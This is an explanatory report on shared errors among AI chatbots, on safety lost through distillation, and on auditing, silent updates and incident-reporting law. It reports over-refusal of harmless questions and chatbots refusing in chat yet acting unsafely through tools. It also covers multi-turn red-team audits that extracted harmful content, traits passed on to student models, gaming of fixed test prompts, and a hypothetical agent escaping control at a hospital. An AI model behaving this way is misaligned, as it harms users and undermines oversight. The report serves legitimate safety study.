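In the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to a pair of models' agreement, and sharing a base architecture added about 8. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they had different developers and designs. Faulty questions may explain part of this, because when the answer key is wrong, good models will all be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer.

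A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Comparisons like this could help outsiders spot a common origin that companies have not disclosed.

Later studies found similar patterns in other tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

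*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any measure of excess agreement between models depends on which models and questions researchers include, and on how much agreement they would expect from independent models. For example, models may fail on the same questions because those questions are hard, and a baseline that accounts for difficulty will leave less agreement to explain.

Products can also be alike in some ways and different in others. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) examined entries to programming competitions and found that AI made the form of the code more alike, but not necessarily the strategy behind it. Entrants could see their scores on a public leaderboard, while a private leaderboard scored their entries on data they couldn't see. When entries were more alike, their scores as a group fell further from the public leaderboard to the private one.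 Chatbots tuned to the same public safety tests might likewise all do worse in real use than on those tests, though nobody has tested this directly.

Shared errors do the most damage to people who rely on a second opinion. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. Even with 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the employers had ranked applicants at random. Some of the 20% may have been the weakest candidates, so the gap may not all be due to error. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that using one algorithm everywhere makes this kind of exclusion more likely, and think the case against doing so is weaker than critics suppose. Their argument is about decisions such as hiring and lending,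 and is less reassuring for someone who asks two assistants about a symptom and gets the same wrong answer from both.

### How many independent checks?

If nine chatbots all have clean records, that is weaker evidence than it sounds when the chatbots are alike. The average of k independent measurements has a variance of 1/k times that of a single measurement. If every pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance falls only to (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. The k measurements are therefore worth

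k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.5, nine products count as 9/5, or 1.8. Adding more products never brings the total above 1/ρ, which here is 2.

By this formula, the three forecasting models with a correlation of 0.77 count as about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 would count as about 2.1.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families. Each model judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared its answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on less than one. A majority vote of the nine was right 72.0% of the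 time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% expected from independent judges of the same quality. The difficulty of the items, measured by how much people disagreed about them, explained only about 7% of the shortfall.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. On the Colombian law questions, a vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 had the right answer.

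The formula uses only the average correlation between pairs of models, and Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that this average can't determine how often every model fails at once. All 67 models tested failed on the same 5.2% of maths problems, about 2.5 times the share that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise figures. This estimate rests on only 17 problems, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 to 3.4. Faults that every product shares are especially troublesome for oversight, because users can't avoid them by switching chatbots and testers can't notice them by comparing products.

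Shared errors also affect the tests themselves, because developers use AI models to look for faults in other models' replies. One precaution is to choose a checker from a different company. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open-weight models from five families. They trained simple classifiers to read from each model's internal activity whether the model treated a claim as true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

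A checker's accuracy matters as well as its independence. If two checkers each accept a false claim with probability p, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept it with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). With p at 20%, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces their shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering p to 15% and leaving ρ at 0.36 reduces them to 6.8%. A company that switches to a more independent but less accurate checker may therefore accept more false claims.

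### Refusals vary more than knowledge

Most of these studies are about facts and reasoning. When researchers test how models handle harmful or sensitive requests, the differences between companies' models are much larger.

*IndicSafe* (2026) tested ten models on the same 6,000 prompts, in 12 South Asian languages. The share of unsafe replies was 49.5% for Alibaba's Qwen, 45.5% for Mistral's model and 20.7% for GPT-4o. Grok-3's replies were safe 84% of the time, so at most 16% were unsafe. Qwen's result would have been far too high as an estimate for Grok-3. The models' failures might still overlap if the safer models failed mostly on prompts that the others also failed.

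Models from the same family are a better guide to one another. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) examined 21 models and found that each family's pattern of refusing and complying stayed stable across generations and sizes. The paper attributes this to the later stage of training, which it says shapes this behaviour more than a model's size or design does. Similarly, in OpenAI's simulated deployments, the previous version's failure rates were often a good forecast of the next version's. The paper also found that its conclusions changed considerably depending on the benchmark and the model used to judge replies, so a comparison between two chatbots means little unless both took the same test with the same judge.

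### What survives distillation and further training

If later training determines how a model handles dangerous requests, further training can change that behavior, even unintentionally. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) started with three small models that already refused many harmful requests. They used distillation to train each one to imitate a larger model in the same family, with about 15,000 harmless examples. The small models became more willing to help with harmful requests, even though the larger models had also been through safety training. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on two benchmarks when the training examples used the models' usual chat format.

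| Small model | SORRY-Bench, before | SORRY-Bench, after | HarmBench, before | HarmBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 27% | 31% | 12% | 40% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16% | 51% | 12% | 20% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 36% | 41% | 18% | 31% |

Ordinary further training on the same examples, without a larger model to imitate, also raised all six figures. Presenting the examples as plain text harmed Gemma and Qwen much less, but Llama's rate on HarmBench still rose to 30%. Two companies could therefore start with the same model and the same harmless data and end up with products that differ greatly in safety because they formatted the data differently.

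All three models became more useful by the study's measure while their refusals weakened, so a company that checked only the quality of the answers would have seen an improvement. *SPQR* (2025) found the same unnoticed loss of safety in image generators.

An experiment with medical models had a more extreme result. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025), researchers trained a general model on a medical model's answers. On 50 harmful medical prompts, the medical model gave 33 unsafe replies, the original general model 23, and the newly trained model 43. The new model was less safe than either of the models it came from, so testing those two would not have revealed this. With only 50 prompts, the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

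Distillation can improve some safety-related behaviours and worsen others. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) measured several of these behaviours in models distilled from a teacher that reasons step by step. In one test of attempts to extract private information, the distilled models leaked it 50% of the time, compared with 97% for ordinary assistants. But they refused 32% of harmless moral questions, compared with 0.5% for ordinary assistants. A single overall safety score could hide both differences.

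A student model may inherit faults from its teacher that aren't visible in the training data. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) describes earlier research on "subliminal learning", in which a student model picked up its teacher's hidden traits from unrelated data. The effect seems to depend largely on the two models sharing a base model. A developer that distils within its own family of models therefore can't rule out an inherited fault by reading the training data. *DART* (2026) suggests that distillation passes on explicit skills but loses the unstated limits that kept the teacher's replies safe, though this is still a hypothesis.

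Safe behaviour transfers better between models when it is the purpose of the training. *SafeSteer* (2026) reports distilling safety from a teacher model that refused nearly everything into a student that did not copy its habit of refusing harmless requests. But *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that students could be less safe than their teachers even when they were being trained for safety, and that a larger or more capable teacher did not always produce a safer student.

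These experiments show that a teacher's good test results can't replace testing the student. They don't establish that distilled chatbots on the market are unsafe, because nearly all of the evidence comes from small models in research projects. A commercial developer can also add safety training and filters after distillation.

### The same weights in a different product

Even the same model can behave differently once a company gives it tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts to compare what models refused in conversation with what they did when they could act through software. Models sometimes refused an unsafe request in chat but carried it out when they had a tool for it. In the worst cases, this happened with up to 66% of the requests refused in chat. So when a help-desk chatbot that can only talk passes a safety test, that is weak evidence about the safety of an assistant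 that runs on the same model but can send email or move money.

If testers used a model through its developer's website, their results include the effect of the developer's filters. A deployer that downloads the same model doesn't get those filters, so its product may respond unsafely to requests that were handled safely in the test.

Some companies remove safeguards on purpose. In August 2026, the American startup Abliteration launched a version of GLM-5.3 with many of its refusals removed (Wright, 2026, *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*). The Chinese developer Z.ai had released the original, an open-weight model, earlier that month. Abliteration still blocks some content, including text describing child sexual abuse. It says the original model's reasoning and coding abilities "carry over unchanged". If so, tests of GLM-5.3's hacking skills still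 apply to the new product, but tests of how often it refuses hacking requests do not. Because developers can't keep refusals in place after releasing an open-weight model, it is more useful to test what the model can do without them.

### When Europe accepts a similar model

The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lets developers rely on an earlier model and skip some steps if the new one is a "similarly safe or safer model". This applies separately to each type of serious risk, so a model could qualify on cyberattack risk but not on biological weapons risk.

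The developer needs a "safe reference model" for the comparison. This model must either have been on the market before the code was published in July 2025 or have gone through the code's full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the EU's AI Office. The developer must also know the model well. The code assumes this for the developer's own models, but for another company's model only if the developer has all the information it would need for a full assessment, including the weights. A company that quickly releases a chatbot similar to a rival's closed model normally lacks this access, so it can't use the rival's model as its reference.

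The new model must then meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm in question.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference, including in safeguards, that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and has no other good reason to think it is greater.

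According to the code's text in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, a model that qualifies does not need independent outside testing for that risk before launch. The developer also does not have to give outside researchers free access after launch. According to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the developer is also exempt from publishing summaries of its safety work. It must still explain to the AI Office why the model qualifies.

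A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, called the clause "pretty broad ranging". The clause is of little use for a new flagship model, which will usually score higher than the last one, but much more useful for the smaller, cheaper versions that developers often distil from their flagships. The experiments above give reason for concern about these versions, because one can easily score no higher than the original on tests of ability and yet refuse less. The third condition covers weaker safeguards, but only if the developer knows about the difference or has good reason to suspect it. Thorough tests of the smaller model's refusals would reveal the difference, but a developer that didn't run them might still believe that the model qualified.

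The code also says that if a reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another one or complete the steps it skipped. At OpenAI's recent pace of a new version about every seven weeks, three more versions could come out in that time. In the example at the start of this section, news of the other product's failure immediately raised the estimated risk from 4.8% to 23%, which is an argument for a shorter deadline.

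### The American rule for medical devices

The United States has used a similar rule for medical devices since 1976. Under the 510(k) process, a company can sell many kinds of device after showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. It must also have either the same technology or a different one that raises no new kinds of safety question and is as safe and effective. Most applications include no clinical trial. The riskiest devices normally go through a stricter process, premarket approval, in which the company must provide direct evidence of safety and effectiveness.

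Both systems allow comparisons with older products that may never have been fully assessed. Devices on the market before the 1976 law could serve as predicates, though the FDA had never reviewed most of them. Similarly, models from before July 2025 can serve as reference models without a full assessment under the EU code. But in the American system, a device cleared by comparison can itself become a predicate, so small differences can add up over a long chain. The EU code appears to prevent this for newer models by requiring them to have completed the full assessment before they can serve as reference models.

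A regulator that accepts comparisons also needs to track which models rely on which, so that a serious fault in one leads to new tests of the others. The EU code gives the AI Office part of that record by requiring developers to name and justify their reference models in their reports. But the code covers only the most advanced models, and it doesn't require a deployer that modifies a smaller open-weight model to report which model it started from.

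## Who watches the chatbots after launch?

Once a chatbot is public, its maker can see millions of real conversations, but only those on its own service. Outside testers can put the same questions to several chatbots, but they can't see real conversations and often don't know which version of a model they're testing. Nobody sees the whole market, and some uses leave no record with any company.

### What each company can see

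A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can find problems in several ways. Automated detectors flag conversations that look dangerous, and staff review some of them. Users complain or rate replies as bad. The company can also take a random sample of conversations and count the failures, as OpenAI's researchers did to check their forecasts for GPT-5.4. Detectors find only the kinds of problem they were built to recognise, and users rarely complain about a fault they enjoy, such as flattery. A random sample avoids both limitations but has to be very large to reveal rare failures.

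Detectors also raise many false alarms. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 100 million daily conversations involve a real plan to hurt someone. A detector that catches 90% of these, and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, would flag about 100,000 conversations a day, of which 90 would involve a real plan. The company therefore needs further rules for which flagged conversations its staff read and when they act.

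*Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) describes a case decided by such a rule. In the months before an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, OpenAI's systems flagged the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT. About a dozen employees reviewed the account, and some urged the company to contact the police. Its leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" threat. Chief executive Sam Altman later apologised, and OpenAI lowered the threshold.

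A company's ability to detect warning signs may also depend on how long someone has used its chatbot. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026), testers with Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account. No parent received an alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, which suggests that they depend on accumulated history. If so, a teenager who switches to a rival chatbot loses that history.

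An organisation that deploys another company's model knows less about the technology than the developer does, but it sees more of the consequences. The US Department of Veterans Affairs lets its staff use two general-purpose chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Clinicians use them for patient records, although neither is specifically a clinical tool, according to Nextgov's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026). If a chatbot's mistake in a record leads to a mistake in treatment, the department is much better placed to find out than the developer. Its inspector general, VA OIG, recommended adding AI risks to existing patient safety programmes and training staff to recognise and report problems. But the department can't see whether other customers have had the same problems.

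Some patterns of misuse are invisible to every company. A person might get a refusal from one chatbot, part of an answer from a second and the rest from a third. The first company sees a request it refused, and the other two may see nothing alarming. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no company sees the conversation.

Market pressure does little to fill these gaps. A maker will notice if its chatbot loses users by refusing too much. But as Steel and colleagues point out, the maker rarely loses a customer when its chatbot harms someone, and often nobody but the person harmed learns of it.

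### Changes that users can't see

A silent update happens when a company changes how a deployed system behaves without publicly disclosing the change. The company may retrain the model, rewrite the system prompt, adjust a filter or send some users' questions to a cheaper model. Any of these can make earlier safety tests out of date.

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined whether outsiders could tell when this happens. They scored nine developers that offer models online: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Their scorecard has 29 questions, worth up to 37 points in total, on topics such as version names, release notes, safety reports and whether outsiders may run their own tests. The average score was 16.4 points, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest with 23 points and Meta lowest with 8.

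The answers to individual questions tell us more than the average:

| What the developer does | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Gives its models dated or numbered names | 9 |
| Publishes safety results as figures | 7 |
| Compares the safety of successive versions | 6 |
| Documents a name that always refers to exactly the same version | 5 |
| Lists the exact version that each general name currently refers to | 2 |
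| Points out safety-related changes in its release notes | 2 |
| Names the exact version it tested | 1 |
| Lets an outsider confirm that the system in use is the one it tested | 0 |

Most of these companies publish substantial test results, but readers can't be sure which system the results describe. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, for example, reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers who rent the model can choose a dated version, such as the one from August 7, 2025, but the card doesn't specify which version produced the results.

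Anthropic came closest to closing this gap. It states in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it tested the final released version. But some of the figures for dangerous abilities are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Even when a company names the exact version it tested, outsiders must trust its claim that the same weights, system prompt and filters are in use.

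DeepSeek has offered software developers a model under the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024, but it replaced the model behind that name repeatedly, with ten documented releases in nineteen months. A business that tested its help desk in the first month and never changed its own software would have ended up with a very different model. DeepSeek listed the releases in its public notes, so they weren't silent updates in the strict sense, but a customer who didn't read the notes couldn't have learned about the changes from the name.

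Users of the public apps generally know even less. Seven of the nine developers run a consumer chatbot, and none discloses exactly which version the chatbot is running at a given time. When Steel and colleagues tested ChatGPT with a free account in May and June 2026, it mostly used a small model, GPT-5.3-mini, but occasionally began a conversation with the more powerful GPT-5.5 and switched to a weaker model partway through.

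The same model can also differ between the companies that host it. Abraham and Bucknall examined seven hosts: AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate. Azure adds content filters by default that OpenAI's own service for developers doesn't have. Hosts may store a model's weights less precisely to save money, which can affect its replies. Only Together AI discloses this for each model. On a separate four-point scale for hosts, Fireworks AI scored two and the others scored three.

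Better records are possible. The hosting service Replicate labels each deployment with a code computed from its contents, so a tester can note the code and later request the same deployment. Developers of closed models could publish similar codes without revealing the weights, though outsiders would have to trust the developers to report the right codes.

The study measures what companies disclose, not how often they make silent changes or whether those changes do any harm. One person did all the scoring, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score. The co-author did not score the companies independently, so there is no measure of how closely two raters would agree. Meta's service was partly closed to outsiders during the study. The zero in the table is more reliable than the 44.4% average, because the researchers searched specifically for counterexamples and found none,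 whereas the average depends on how many points they gave each question.

### The same questions for several chatbots

Steel and colleagues at McGill University tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI on six kinds of harm listed in a Canadian bill: non-consensual intimate images, bullying of children, self-harm by children, hatred, violence and terrorism. They chose ten harmful goals and tried each up to three times in English and three times in French. An AI model played a determined user, with up to 20 messages per conversation, and another model judged the replies. For every chatbot except Meta AI, they tested the public app and the API, the connection that other companies' software uses.

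Of the 420 valid conversations, 145 (35%) ended with the chatbot fully producing the harmful content. The table shows the share for each system, based on 60 conversations per system.

| Chatbot | API | Public app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| Claude | 2% | 7% |
| Meta AI | Not available | 5% |

The gaps between companies are far too large to be due to chance, but the reasons are less clear. ChatGPT's app may have done better than its API because it had extra safeguards or ran different models. Meta AI's low figure comes mostly from a filter that blocked 87% of its conversations, often at a harmless opening message. The researchers didn't measure how often chatbots wrongly refused ordinary requests, so a chatbot that refused almost everything could have scored well.

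The result of one conversation also did not reliably predict the result of the next. In 27% of the combinations of goal, language and system, the chatbot gave in on one attempt and held out on another.

In an earlier study, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten chatbots. The testers posed as 13-year-olds in the United States and Ireland and collected more than 700 responses, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. On average, the chatbots gave practical help with planning violence about 75% of the time, Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports. Meta AI did so in 97% of its responses.

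That test ran in November and December 2025, about six months before the McGill audit, in which Meta AI did much better. Meta may have improved its product in between, but the two tests also used different questions, accounts and scoring. Several companies said they had since updated their chatbots, according to SOFX's *eight of ten ai chatbots assisted teen users planning violent attacks*. Google said it had added stricter filters, and OpenAI objected that the testers had used adversarial tactics to get around its safeguards. Without a public record of versions and filters, the main way to check whether an update worked is to run the same test again.

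ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced information that could help someone plan an attack, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a November 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office.

To study less deliberate misuse, Common Sense Media and a Stanford mental health laboratory tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, using teen accounts where possible. Dupré reports in *Fundamentally Unsafe* that the testers sent thousands of messages while posing as teenagers in distress. According to Common Sense Media (2025), all four chatbots missed warning signs of conditions such as eating disorders and psychosis, and their safeguards weakened considerably in long conversations. Single-question tests would not have revealed this weakening.

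The group's tests of ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026, were closer to an experiment. The product is a set of prompts, filters and settings rather than a new model. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT in July and early August, then repeated the same prompts after the launch, using more than 4,000 prompts in all. ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual roleplay, but some other protections got worse. After the launch, it failed to refer users to crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases that called for it. OpenAI replied that the tests did not reflect how its safeguards for teenagers work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026).

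The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk". The Youth AI Safety Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* acknowledges that its ratings involve judgement as well as counting. Common Sense Media says the institute's funders include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, and that the institute has full editorial independence. The funding is a reason for caution when the institute compares the two companies' chatbots, though it evidently didn't prevent a very poor rating for ChatGPT.

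### Companies testing each other

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's models, and both published the results in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more but made more errors. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with simulated misuse than o3 or its own models did.

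Each company had tests that the other lacked. Each also agreed to relax some of its outer safeguards for the exercise, so the results reflect the models more than the chatbots people used. The exercise could not have delayed the models' launch because they were all already public.

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the two companies were close to an agreement to test each other's systems. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes the three developers' separate plan for a standards body without government oversight, which they hoped to launch by early 2027. Rivals have the skill and equipment for such work, but they also choose the terms, and the arrangements may not include smaller companies that quickly release similar chatbots.

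### How quickly the work grows

Outside testers face a problem of multiplication. Suppose there are ten popular chatbots, each with seven new versions a year, and that regulators care about twelve languages and six kinds of risk. That makes

10 × 7 × 12 × 6 = 5,040

combinations to test in a year. A yearly audit of four chatbots, in one version each, two languages and all six kinds of risk, covers 48 of them, or just under 1%. If it covered all ten chatbots and all twelve languages but still tested only one version of each, it would reach 720 combinations, or 14%.

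Every combination counts equally in these percentages. Four very popular chatbots may account for most conversations, so the audit could cover much more than 1% of actual use. But one company may have several products to test. Common Sense Media (2026) assessed the AI answers in Google Search separately from Gemini, partly because parents and schools can't turn those answers off.

Testing only one version would matter less if new versions behaved like old ones. Google released a new model during the McGill audit, so Steel and colleagues ran all their API tests on both. The overall rate of harmful replies barely changed, from 58% to 62%, but the details changed a great deal:

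| Gemini tests through the API | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Bullying of children | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| All tests in English | 57% | 77% |
| All tests in French | 60% | 47% |

The counts for each kind of harm are small, but changes this large are unlikely to be due to chance alone. The new model did much better on the self-harm tests and much worse on the bullying tests, so an auditor who ran only one of these would have missed the opposite change in the other.

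The cost of renting models is not the main obstacle. The McGill team spent about $42 on rental, or 10 cents per valid conversation. At that rate, five conversations for each of the 5,040 combinations would cost about $2,500. These figures exclude staff time and the team's own computing equipment, and the public apps were free to use.

Running that many conversations through public apps would be much harder. Companies use phone checks and other measures to stop people from opening many accounts, and Meta AI's filter sometimes locked the testers out for 24 hours. The testers therefore had to reuse accounts, and a chatbot that remembers past conversations might behave differently in later ones. They found no sign of this in the replies but couldn't rule it out. Someone also has to write realistic tests in each language and check the scores an AI model assigns.

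### Permission to test

A company's terms of service can make independent testing legally risky. Abraham and Bucknall found restrictions at six of the nine developers. Cohere's terms explicitly forbid using its service for benchmarking. The terms of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict using their services to build or support competing products, a restriction that a company could plausibly apply to some tests. An academic comparing chatbots' refusals probably faces less risk from a clause about competing products than a rival developer does, but can't be certain.

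Companies sometimes enforce these clauses. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under one of them, and benchmarking was among its concerns, according to press reports. That same summer, the two companies were testing each other's models by agreement. The contrast shows that outside testing depends heavily on the developer's consent, which is also a problem before launch.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a safe harbour, which would legally protect people who test chatbots in good faith for research, auditing or public oversight. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the company within a set time. Barring commercial aims would keep rivals from using the protection to copy a product, but it could also exclude private testing companies. A company told about a test in advance could treat the tester's account differently, so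 notifying it afterwards would better protect the results.

A safe harbour would protect testers but wouldn't give them any information. The EU's voluntary code goes further and normally calls for developers of the most advanced models to give some outside researchers free access after launch. Even with this access, researchers can't see how often real users run into a fault. They would need data from the company's own monitoring, and none of the four companies in the McGill audit publishes incident data for its consumer chatbot.

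### When to test again

Since nobody can test everything, it would help to know which changes call for a new test. Many rules refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without defining them in terms of behaviour. The European Commission offers a threshold based on computing power, but that threshold mainly concerns further training, and a company could rewrite a system prompt or weaken a filter with almost no computing.

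Abraham and Bucknall suggest matching the duty to the type of change:

| What changes | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| A dangerous ability appears, or abilities or refusals change by more than a set amount | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
| Replies to a large fixed set of prompts drift beyond a set limit | Update the public documentation |
| The company alters a system prompt, filter, tool or other component | Record and disclose the change within a set time |

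The last duty would cover many changes that don't alter the model's weights. It wouldn't delay urgent repairs, because the company could disclose them afterwards. For example, Microsoft could still have capped Bing Chat's conversations at five turns within days of launch.

The choice of measurement strongly affects the other two. A trigger based on Gemini's overall rate of harmful replies would probably have missed the change between the two models, since the rate rose by only four percentage points. Separate triggers for each kind of harm would have caught the jump in bullying, but with only six conversations per model, they would also produce false alarms. More conversations would reduce the false alarms at little extra cost.

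Companies could also learn to do well on the fixed prompts while getting worse elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly or letting approved outsiders use secret ones. Developers are likely to resist such rules because the rules would add costs and limit how quickly they can adjust a product. The rules would work better for models that run on a company's own servers than for open-weight models that others have modified.

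## Do companies report failures and learn from each other's?

Developers of the most advanced models must report some serious failures to governments, but none of the main AI laws requires them to warn the makers of similar chatbots. Many failures also fall below the legal thresholds for reporting. Companies therefore learn about each other's failures mostly from news reports, from what other companies choose to publish, and from a private exchange among a few large developers.

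### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55*). An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to health, property or the environment.

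The voluntary code of practice gives these providers two to 15 days to report, depending on the harm. The Act itself sets no fixed number of days. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. The first report must cover the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. A root cause analysis can come later, with a final report due within 60 days after the company resolves the incident.

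The European Commission's *Article 73* separately requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants, to report an incident to the authority in the country where it happened. A general-purpose chatbot isn't normally a high-risk system, but it could become one if a company sold it for hiring. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the high-risk duties now begin in December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and in August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety rules.

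If one company makes both the model and the high-risk system, the system falls under the AI Office instead of a national authority, according to the European Commission's *Article 75*. The makers of two hiring assistants with the same fault might therefore report to different authorities. National authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident immediately, so the Commission should eventually have both reports.

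California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define "critical safety incident" in the same narrow way. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* identifies the reporting deadline as one of the main differences between the two laws.

| | EU: most advanced models | EU: high-risk systems | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025 | December 2027 or August 2028 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
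| What counts | A death or other serious harm; under the code, also a serious cybersecurity breach | A death or other serious harm | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from loss of control or from theft of or tampering with weights; some deception of the developer | Same as California |
| Who reports | Developer | Provider of the system | Developer of a model above 10^26 operations | Same as California |
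| To whom | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | National authority or AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | Under the code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
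| What becomes public | Nothing required | Nothing required | Anonymised annual summary from January 2027 | Anonymised annual summary from January 2028 |

In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

All these deadlines depend on what the company knows, so a developer with poor monitoring may report late without breaking the rules. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours begin once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, even if it hasn't made a formal decision. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, a term more open to dispute.

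In New York, every developer above the computing threshold must report incidents, but the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) penalizes only those with annual revenue above $500 million for failing to report. New York's law also lacks SB 53's whistleblower protections, which matter if an employee thinks the company should have reported something and didn't.

It isn't always clear which companies the state laws cover. In late January 2026, OpenAI and xAI were the only developers publicly known to have passed SB 53's computing threshold, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Others may have passed it without disclosing how much computing they used.

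The incident reports are exempt from public-records requests in both states. California's first annual summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. An incident that the state reviews in February 2027 might not appear in a summary until January 2028, and then only in anonymised and aggregated form.

### One fault in five chatbots

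Suppose five chatbots give the same dangerously wrong advice about combining two medicines. A large developer runs chatbot A on its own model and rents that model to the company behind B. C runs on a smaller, open-weight version of the same model. D's maker trained its model on A's answers. E's developer, another large company, trained its model separately on much the same data. The developers of A and E follow the EU code and are above the American thresholds. None of these laws requires the makers of B, C and D to report incidents.

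A user in France dies after following A's advice. Times run from the day A's developer learns that its chatbot was involved. The last column shows a different accident, in which a version of A that can operate software escapes its developer's control, irreversibly damages a hospital's systems and injures patients.

| Who learns of it | Death after bad advice | Loss of control at a hospital |
|---|---|---|
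| A's developer | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| EU AI Office | By day 10 | By day 2 |
| New York's office, from 2027 | No report required | By day 3 |
| California's office | No report required | By day 15 |
| Makers of B, C, D and E | No deadline | No deadline |
| The public | No deadline | No deadline, apart from the annual summaries |

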